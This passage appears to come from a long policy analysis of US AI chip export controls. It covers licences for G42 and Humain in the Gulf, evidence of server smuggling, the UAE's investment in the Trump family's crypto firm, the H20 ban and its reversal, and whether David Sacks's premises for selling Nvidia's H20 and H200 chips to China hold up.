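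Neither case settles the question of control. After BIS relaxed the rules in July 2026, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE had been a great partner in the war with Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the conflict had not changed the company's plans in the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

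### Can inspectors just count the racks?

Sacks told his audience in Riyadh that there was "a great deal of misunderstanding about the diversion of GPUs", the processors that Nvidia sells for AI, according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*. A month later he argued that inspectors could simply count the two-ton racks. Counting is practical for the newest chips in a known building. Nvidia fits 72 GB300s into a rack, so the 35,000 that G42 could buy under the November licence would fill fewer than 500 racks, which one inspector could count in a day.

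Counting installed servers misses any that resellers ship elsewhere before installation. Many of the chips in demand in China also come in much smaller machines. A standard H100 server holds eight chips and takes up only part of a rack.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The shipments and attempted shipments ran from October 2024 to May 2025, the month of Sacks's speech in Riyadh.

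A case from March 2026 is an even bigger problem for his argument. Prosecutors in New York charged three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged the conspirators set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. If so, an inspector could have counted the right number of machines and still missed the diversion. A proper check would have to verify serial numbers or test that the machines work.

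Court cases cannot show how much smuggling goes undetected, so researchers look at trade figures. Nanos, Patel and Sherman compared Taiwanese and Chinese customs records in *No Red Flags*, a December 2026 analysis for SemiAnalysis. China recorded imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan recorded sending there. Taiwan lists the country it ships to, while China lists the country where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

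A gap like this can have innocent causes, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so the analysts looked at prices. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The analysts estimated the value of the suspect trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Using their own supply-chain data as well, they estimated that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, which is 50% more than the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus.

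The 1.5-gigawatt figure deserves some caution, because Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private sources and sell the underlying model to subscribers. But the trade figures are public, and even half the estimated amount would be smuggling on an industrial scale. Sacks's claim has not held up as a general statement about diversion.

None of this evidence concerns the Gulf. The routes SemiAnalysis names run through Southeast Asia and the United States, which it believes is the largest source. The two criminal cases do not involve Humain, G42 or the Abu Dhabi campus. This is mildly encouraging for Sacks, but there has been little time for problems to emerge in the Gulf projects, since the first campus buildings were only just ready for testing in December 2026.

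Smuggling chips from the campus should also be fairly difficult, because it will have large American tenants with a lot to lose and BIS has an export control officer in the country. The wider UAE is harder to police. BIS said in its July rule that it works with the Emirati authorities to keep illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's busy transport links.

### The UAE's investment in the Trump family's crypto company

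While Emirati officials were negotiating for chips, companies tied to Sheikh Tahnoon were doing business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump and Witkoff families founded in 2024. In early May 2025, Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX, an investment firm that the sheikh chairs, would use World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

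USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value at one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars that buyers pay for the tokens and keeps the interest, so the $2 billion could earn World Liberty tens of millions of dollars a year. Two weeks after the announcement, Trump unveiled the chip agreement in Abu Dhabi.

The Times found that some of the same people were involved in both deals. Steve Witkoff argued inside the government for giving the UAE chips while his family's company was securing the investment, and he still had a financial interest in World Liberty that August. Fiacc Larkin, a senior executive at G42, had been an adviser to World Liberty since January. Three ethics lawyers told the paper that the two deals broke with longstanding American norms.

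The White House called the crypto transaction "totally unrelated to any government business" and said Witkoff was still selling his interest. MGX said it had compared several stablecoins and picked USD1 for business reasons. The reporters wrote that they had no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

In early 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported a second investment. Four days before Trump's inauguration, it said, Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the two representatives who signed the deal also held senior positions at G42, and quoted a denial that the deal was connected to the administration's decisions on chips.

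The dates show that the president's family had a financial relationship with the man who controls G42 before the administration made any decision about G42's chips, and that Witkoff had a conflict of interest, whatever his motives. Senators Warren and Murphy argued in November 2025 that he may have helped the UAE in exchange for personal gain. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee later counted at least ten policy decisions in the UAE's favour and raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

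The favourable decisions that followed the investment are a good reason to investigate, but they are poor evidence that the investment caused them, because there were many other motives for the deals. Sheikh Tahnoon had been asking for chips since the Biden years, Nvidia wanted the sales, and Sacks already favoured selling widely. Humain, which the reports about World Liberty do not link to the crypto deals, received the same 35,000-chip licence as G42. The lack of an explicit bargain would not settle the matter either, since officials can favour a business partner without anyone spelling out terms. Establishing whether the investment influenced the decisions would take internal messages or testimony about why Trump and Witkoff wanted the agreement.

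The UAE had also given the administration military help before the July 2026 rule. The Journal reported that Emirati officials asked the White House for better access to chips soon after the war with Iran began. BIS cited the UAE's support in the war when it granted the exemption.

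## The H20 chip: blocked, allowed again and refused by China, April to September 2025

While officials argued over how many chips to sell to the Gulf, the administration changed its policy on China twice. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, the strongest AI chip the company could still legally ship there. In July it promised to let sales resume. Chinese regulators then pressed companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia sold very few.

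### The April restriction

In February, after DeepSeek's success, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that officials had been working on such controls for months. Chinese companies expected a ban and stocked up, ordering $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year.

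On 4 April Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. Five days later Feng and Allyn reported that the White House had put the controls on hold after the dinner. One of their anonymous sources said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American AI data centres. The reporters could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump that evening. Another source blamed earlier delays on a shortage of staff at BIS. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, told NPR (2025) that "we don't have time to waste".

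The government ended the hold on the controls on 9 April, the day the story came out, by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", as Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors. The official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The H20's TPP was just low enough to escape the 2023 rule, so officials wrote the new requirement to cover the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

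The government imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that officials had not published a corresponding rule by mid-July. They therefore had no regulation to repeal when Trump changed his mind.

Nvidia warned that unsold stock and purchase commitments would cost it up to $5.5 billion, and its shares fell about 6%. For the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion and H20 sales of $4.6 billion, so it probably never filled most of the $16 billion in Chinese orders.

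### What Sacks said about it at the time

Sacks defended the restriction later that week in the All-In Podcast episode *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood*, arguing that computing speed was no longer the only measure of a chip's power. Newer AI models learn through reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) and do much of their computation while answering a question. He said memory bandwidth mattered more for these purposes, and that the H20 had about 20% more of it than the H100. "I think there's a view that this chip is just frankly too good," he concluded.

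Sacks answered critics of the restriction by asking, "would you sell them everything?" He thought some technologies were too sensitive to sell to China, and that the only real argument was about where to draw the line. One of his co-hosts later argued that a ban would force China to make its own chips.

He also wanted tougher enforcement. He called the use of shell companies to get around the controls "a very big problem" and complained that many Western companies ignored it because it was profitable. He said BIS was one of the few parts of the government that needed more staff. He clearly took evasion more seriously in April than in his remarks on diversion in Riyadh a month later. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, since his main example in April was a front company that had tricked TSMC into making parts for Huawei's Ascend chips, whereas in Riyadh he was talking about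 the smuggling of finished Nvidia chips.

It is unclear how much of this was his own opinion. "There's a view" is a cautious way for an official to describe a policy, and he may have been defending a decision others had made. Still, he understood the main technical argument against selling the H20 and explained it well.

### Huang's lobbying and the Oval Office meeting

Huang spent the next three months trying to get the decision reversed. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted White House officials sympathetic to global business, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. Nvidia spent nearly $1.9 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024 (The Express Tribune, 2025).

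On 10 July Huang met Trump in the Oval Office. He told Trump that the whole world should run on American chips and that leaving China's huge market to local companies was a serious error. Sacks sat nearby and supported him, according to the Times, which relied on two anonymous sources. By the end of the nearly hour-long meeting, Trump had said that Nvidia's chips could return to China. It is unclear from this account how much Sacks's support influenced Trump.

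Nvidia announced the news in a post on 14 July, while Huang was visiting Beijing. The company said the government had assured it that "licenses will be granted" (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). In the same post, it introduced another chip for China, a graphics processor for factories and logistics that already complied with the US rules.

### The reasons officials gave

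Officials explained the reversal in several ways over the following month.

| Official | Reason for allowing H20 sales |
|---|---|
| David Sacks, 15 July | The chip is out of date, and selling it takes business away from Huawei |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, 15 July | Chinese developers will come to depend on American technology; the sales are also part of a deal on rare-earth magnets |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary, mid-July | The restriction was a bargaining tool in trade talks, and Huawei already has an equivalent chip |
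| Donald Trump, 11 August | The chip is obsolete but still has a market |

Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", a software term for something that still works but that its makers have moved on from. In the same interview he said the United States should not sell China its best chips, according to Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). He told another interviewer that day that selling the H20 would blunt Huawei's efforts to win more of the global market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

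In both April and July, Sacks favoured selling China some chips but not the most advanced. In April he described the H20 as arguably too good to sell because of its memory. In July he judged the same chip by its age and counted it among those that could be sold.

Lutnick was blunter. According to *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025), he wanted to stay a step ahead of what Chinese companies could build so that their developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", and he ranked the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Newsio (2025) reported that he also linked the sales to an agreement on rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and many other manufacturers need. China had restricted exports of the magnets that spring.

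Trump called the H20 "obsolete" at a press conference in August, as *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China* recounts. By then he had agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue.

These explanations were hard to reconcile. If the H20 was obsolete, Chinese companies would have had little reason to choose it over Huawei's chips, let alone become addicted to it. Sacks and Lutnick's argument required the chip to be old by American standards but attractive by Chinese ones. That was a fair description, but it undercut the suggestion that selling the chip was harmless. Bessent's claim that Huawei already had an equivalent also weakened Lutnick's defense of the sales, which was that American chips would stay ahead.

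Sacks presented the sales as good for the United States in themselves, while Lutnick and Bessent described them as something it had traded away. Both could be true if each side wanted what the other had. Arnie Bellini, a technology investor, made roughly this case in Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China*, arguing that the United States would get the minerals and Chinese buyers would still depend on Nvidia's software. But if the US government expected to gain from the sales anyway, it didn't need magnets in return for allowing them.

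The most serious conflict was over why the administration had imposed the restriction. In June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress under oath that the government based its controls on national security and foreign policy, and denied using them for leverage in trade talks. Bessent had told the Senate after talks in London that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths", according to Rhodium Group. But in July he called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip" that the administration had used in those talks and an earlier round in Geneva.

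The timing offers some support for both accounts. Officials were preparing controls on the H20 well before the trade war escalated in April, which suggests a genuine security concern. But the government sent Nvidia its letter on the same day that Trump raised tariffs on China to 125%, and shortly after China put export controls on seven rare earths. Perhaps officials drew up the restriction for security reasons, as Kessler said, and the trade dispute then determined when they imposed it and when they dropped it, which would be consistent with Bessent's account.

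### The letters of protest

The first detailed objection came from a Republican, John Moolenaar, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and had supported the April ban. On 18 July he wrote to Lutnick that officials were comparing the H20 with the wrong chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He argued that it should be compared with the chips Chinese companies could make in large numbers, not with the better chips Americans had, and that it was far ahead of the Chinese ones.

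Moolenaar cited Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. American companies expected to install more than 14 million AI chips that year. Rhodium Group mentions higher projections for Huawei, of 700,000 or more, which include chips made with parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. Even 700,000 would have been only 5% of the American figure.

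Moolenaar's claim that H20s had "directly enabled" DeepSeek's R1 model was less well supported. DeepSeek did use H20s, but it also had the more powerful H800s. His other, more specific example was Tencent, a large Chinese technology company that had reportedly trained a model on H20s. He thought Tencent had almost certainly used more than about 4,550 of them together. A cluster that size would meet the US definition of a supercomputer, the risk the government had cited in April.

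Moolenaar proposed allowing sales of chips slightly better than the best that China could make, and in August he added that China's total AI computing power should stay below 10% of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). The first part is close to Lutnick's idea of staying one step ahead, but the two men disagreed, mostly about whether the H20 was one step ahead or several.

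Twenty former officials and policy experts wrote to Lutnick on 28 July, in a letter published by ARI (2025), or Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president was one of them. Other signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and David Feith, whom Trump had fired from the National Security Council in April. They called the decision "a strategic misstep" and made four main claims:

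- The H20 was better than the H100 at inference, even though the government already barred sales of the H100 to China.
- Making H20s used up components and factory capacity that could have gone to chips for American companies.
- The Chinese military would end up using the chips, or the AI models that ran on them, because Beijing requires civilian technology companies to support its armed forces.
- Reversing the ban would make allies and rivals doubt American resolve, and encourage China to demand more.

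The claim about factory capacity was true of new H20s but not of those already made. Nvidia had just written off billions of dollars in H20 stock and purchase commitments, and Huang said in August that the company had "supply ready to ship", according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Selling leftover chips would have taken very little supply from American buyers. The claim about inference was stronger, and nearly matched the one Sacks had made on his podcast in April. Yet by July he was dismissing the H20 as a "heavily deprecated chip", a remark that Export Compliance Daily (2025) contrasted with the letter.

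Democrats objected more to the way Trump had made the decision. Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote on 27 July that export controls were legally intended to protect national security and serve foreign policy, not to win trade concessions. In their letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), they contrasted Kessler's testimony with later statements by Lutnick and Bessent. They argued that the administration either was letting China buy chips it considered dangerous or had cost a major American company billions of dollars to gain leverage in tariff talks.

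They also inferred from reports of the Oval Office meeting that Trump had not consulted the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. That goes further than the evidence, because a president can announce a decision at the end of a meeting after weeks of advice, and Bessent's account suggests officials had been discussing the H20 since the Geneva talks in May. But none of the officials who defended the reversal cited a new security assessment, which would have been the obvious answer.

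Five Democratic senators, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, sent their own letter the next day calling the administration's position "extremely troubling", as The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors* reported. The protests did not change the policy, and Beijing's opposition to H20 sales was more effective.

### China's response

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator suspected someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor.

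The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but American politicians had given it a pretext. Its statement mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill in May to require security features that could detect smuggling. The administration's AI action plan, published eight days before the summons, had also recommended exploring the idea. Sacks preferred physical inspections, according to Rhodium Group.

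Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" was bound to offend in China, because people there remember the nineteenth-century opium trade as a national humiliation at the hands of foreign powers. Remarks by Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks spread on Chinese social media and damaged Nvidia's image there, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. According to 3DTested, the Financial Times later reported that Lutnick's comments had led Chinese officials to try harder to steer companies away from the H20. During August the authorities told companies to halt orders and use local suppliers.

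However, Beijing had practical reasons to discourage the H20 regardless of Lutnick's remarks. Rhodium Group had warned in July that the Chinese government might not let Nvidia win back customers. In 2024 China's economic planning agency had introduced energy-efficiency rules for data centres that technically ruled out the H20. The Trump administration had also just shown that it could cut off supplies overnight. And if Washington was willing to relax its controls whenever Chinese chips improved, supporting Huawei would bring China better American chips as well as better Chinese ones.

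In September, Chinese regulators found that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law. Days later, news emerged that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. They included ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the search company Baidu, according to Gordon (2025) in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*. The companies also had to cancel their orders, which The Express Tribune described as a stronger step than the earlier guidance on the H20. According to Bishop (2025) in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China*, officials had beforehand called in Huawei and other Chinese chip designers to report how their products compared with the Nvidia chips on sale in China.

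In a post on 18 September, Sacks took the order as proof that China did not need American chips. The order did count against the assumption that Beijing would take every chip it could get, but a government doesn't usually have to forbid companies to buy something they don't want. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s earlier in the year, and some were testing the RTX Pro 6000D when the regulator intervened. The order showed that Beijing was willing to make its companies do without these chips, but not that they could do so without falling behind.

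Beijing may also have been waiting for a better chip. MacKenzie's *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia AI chips* noted that the Trump administration was considering sales of a reduced Blackwell chip at the time. Sacks gave a different explanation in December, when he thought China was also rejecting the more powerful H200. He told Bloomberg that the Chinese wanted independence in semiconductors (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). This is more plausible than the claim that they didn't need the chips, but it weakens the case he made in July, because Nvidia could not take customers from Huawei if the Chinese government would not let them switch.

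### How many H20s Nvidia sold

Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. But it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025).

They were not resolved. The government granted some licences, but H20 sales in the quarter to 26 October came to only about $50 million, TrendForce reported. That was around 1% of H20 sales in the quarter when the restriction began, and it was all Nvidia had earned under the new licences so far, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

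Chinese companies bought so few H20s that the reversal was a poor test of either side's predictions. Moolenaar and the former officials had feared that the chips would power China's next generation of AI, while Sacks had hoped that they would weaken Huawei. Both outcomes depended on large sales in China.

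## Sacks's case for selling older chips to China, and how its premises hold up

Outsiders can check much of Sacks's argument even without large sales in China, because it depends on how good the chips are, how many Huawei can make and what the Chinese government was already doing.

Sacks presented the policy as a way to beat China. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). He gave one of his fullest accounts of it on 16 December 2025, eight days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, in an interview with a conservative radio host (Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025)). Taken together with his earlier remarks, the argument has five premises:

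1. The chips on offer are well behind America's best. In July Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", as Lowe reported, and in December he said the H200 "is now a lagging chip".
2. Without American chips, Huawei takes all of China. "You just don't want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market," he said in July, according to Wccftech.
3. Huawei would use its home market to grow, and then "export chips at low cost all over the world".
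4. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also rely on its software. Selling them older chips would "keep them dependent on that software ecosystem".
5. Strict controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Sacks came close to this when he warned that developers forced onto Huawei's system would start writing software for it. Jensen Huang made the claim outright in December 2026, telling lawmakers that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry (ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)).

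Sacks also told Hewitt that both parties had followed this policy, because Biden's officials had let China buy lagging chips too. This is misleading, because Biden's officials set a fixed limit on chip speed and kept it as chips improved, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place". The H200's speed was over three times the main limit. Under the "sliding scale" that Sacks defended, the best chip China could buy would improve as newer ones came out.

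### How far behind the chips are

| Chip | TPP | Speed in H100 equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | 1.9 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |

*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the TPP scores for the H200 and 910C. The B30A figures are less certain because they come from press reports about a chip that Nvidia had only proposed. The B30A's score also assumes 4-bit arithmetic, which AI companies were not yet known to use for training large models in late 2025. At 8 bits, the score would be about 20,000.

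"Lagging" was a fair description of the H20 as a training chip, but it understated what the H200 could do. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI computing clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute estimated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

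The description became more accurate over time. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, supported the sales. It noted that Hopper dates from 2022 and that Nvidia planned to release Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in 2026. Even the Institute for Progress, which opposed the sales, noted that developers had typically used each generation of chips to train their leading models for about four years.

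However, what China gains from an American chip depends on what else it can get. The H200 has about a third more computing speed and 50% more bandwidth than the 910C. The gap is wider in practice, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Under the plans Huawei published in September 2025, it would not match the H200 until it released the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that, a year after publishing those plans, Huawei brought the training version of that chip forward by three quarters. That would mean early 2027, if Huawei keeps to its schedule.

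In June 2025, Sacks estimated that Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. The administration later justified the H200 sales partly by saying the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest (Advisor Perspectives). By those estimates, the United States would be selling China roughly what Huawei could already design. But designing a good chip is much easier for Huawei than manufacturing it in large numbers.

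### Why a slow chip can generate text quickly

The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, and for some work that makes it the better chip.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 57 times a second and write at most 57 tokens a second for one user. Its processor could do the arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens in that second, so memory limits the speed and most of the processor sits idle. An H100 computes nearly seven times as fast, but its slower memory limits it to about 48 tokens a second.

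The H20 loses this advantage when many people use the model at once. The chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users but the reading of weights does not. In this example, the H20's processor reaches its limit at about 37 users, compared with about 300 for the H100. These figures ignore the extra memory traffic from each user's conversation, so real numbers would be lower. The H20 is poor at training because training, like serving many users, involves processing many tokens together, in this case thousands.

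The H200 also has more memory, so it can serve many more people at a time. The 70-gigabyte model leaves 71 gigabytes free for users' conversations on an H200, compared with 10 on an H100. Nvidia reports that the H200 can do up to twice the H100's inference work, as the Institute for Progress notes.

Fast memory now helps with some training too, because reinforcement learning involves generating huge numbers of trial answers.

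### What 100,000 chips would add

The H100 is a convenient unit for comparing sales of different chips. The conversion depends on what the buyer wants to do:

| Chips sold | H100 equivalents by computing speed | H100 equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H20s | 15,000 | 119,000 |
| 100,000 H200s | 100,000 | 143,000 |

The first column is the better guide to training. The second is an upper limit for generating text when each chip serves few users. A company with a popular product would get much less than that from its H20s.

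For training, 100,000 H200s would roughly equal xAI's Memphis data centre as it stood in late 2024. They would also add substantially to China's own supply. If Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025, all of them 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100s based on their specifications, or 120,000 at the performance DeepSeek measured. 100,000 H200s would provide at least two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output, while the same number of H20s would provide about a tenth.

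Sacks's argument has a serious gap because it doesn't cover how many chips to sell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the most important question was whether China bought a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. A small sale would do little to help Chinese AI or hurt Huawei. To take a large share of the market from Huawei, Nvidia would have to sell China a lot of computing power.

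### Huawei's hold on the Chinese market

Sacks was largely right about who would gain if Nvidia left. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng 2026) reported that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate the country's AI server market. By the end of September, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

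Huawei could win most of the AI chip sales in China and still leave many customers without enough chips. It expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a commentary hostile to the Biden controls. Huang had put the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025, but his figure describes what customers might spend if they could buy freely, and he had a strong incentive to make it large.

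Estimates of its output vary widely, partly because nobody outside the company knows how many of its chips contain parts that TSMC made before the United States discovered the front companies.

| Estimate | Period | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 finished |
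| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 2026 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2026 | 2 million |

The council's Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, made the 2026 forecasts in December 2025. He deliberately set the high case above any public estimate, and even in that case Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower figure, 750,000, for a single year's output of Huawei's newest chips, and says this is less than 1% of what Huawei's American competitors produce.

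Two bottlenecks explain most of the shortfall, and one is the manufacturing process. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines because of American and allied controls. McGuire judged that SMIC could not get past the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Huawei's first chips for 2026, the Ascend 950 models, have a lower TPP than the 910C, which McGuire read as a possible sign of production trouble. The TPP comparison may overstate the decline, because the 950 handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers directly and the 910C does not, so the 950 can be faster at some work despite its lower score.

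The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, but had enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

Production was rising fast in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the fourth quarter as in the first. But according to Peddie, Huawei admitted when it presented its new plans that September that supply could not keep up with demand.

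If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Chinese purchases of H200s do not reduce its sales of Ascend chips, which is a problem for Sacks's argument. The Institute for Progress concluded that American sales would increase China's computing power without much changing Huawei's output.

A decent reply is that competition can hurt a company without reducing the number of chips it sells. With Nvidia in the market, Huawei might have to lower its prices, which would leave it less money for research. Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks at the White House, argued that American sales would cut Huawei's revenue and slow its technical progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Customers who build around Nvidia might also stay with it later, when Huawei has more to sell. But the effect on Huawei's finances depends on Beijing not intervening. In December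 2025, days after Trump approved the H200, Bloomberg reported that China was weighing incentives of up to $70 billion for its chipmakers, almost six times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026.

### Ascend chips outside China

Sacks's fear of cheap Huawei exports has a precedent in 5G mobile networks. *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes how Beijing limited competition at home, giving Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE a huge captive market that helped them subsidise their sales abroad.

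The comparison makes the danger more believable, but it weakens the case for selling chips as the remedy. Beijing created Huawei's protected market, and the United States could not have opened it by offering to sell more. Michael Horowitz, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that trying to drive out Chinese producers by selling into their home market had failed "in every other economic product category" for decades (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, 2025). His claim is too sweeping, but Sacks offered no example of the strategy working.

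AI chips also differ from 5G equipment in that Huawei cannot make enough of them. McGuire said in December 2025 that Chinese companies were not exporting a full system of chips, cloud services and models. He had found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that there was a shortage, so any large export order would take chips away from Chinese customers.

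That could change if production keeps growing. Huawei already sells phones and other devices in many countries, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argued that this presence would help it sell a complete Huawei system if American chips ever lost most of their advantage. This is the best reason to take Sacks's warning seriously, though it concerns the next decade more than his time in office.

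In the shorter term, selling H200s to China could make Chinese exports more likely. McGuire pointed out that Chinese cloud companies with plenty of Nvidia chips could use them to build data centres abroad, or could use them at home and free up some Ascends for export. Foreign customers would then get Chinese cloud services and Chinese models, perhaps running on American chips. McGuire shared Sacks's goal of spreading American technology around the world, but he did not count this as a success. He took the American stack to mean "U.S. chips on U.S. cloud running U.S. models", while Sacks tended to put more weight on the chips.

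### Nvidia's software and the cost of switching

Programmers rarely write instructions for an AI chip directly. On Nvidia's chips they use CUDA, the company's programming platform, and the many libraries and tools that other people have built on it. Sacks called CUDA an operating system, which is roughly right. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and harder to use. A developer who switches from CUDA to CANN may have to rewrite code, find new bugs and retune the program before it runs well. Sacks said that China had several hundred thousand AI developers and that they would rather stay with Nvidia.

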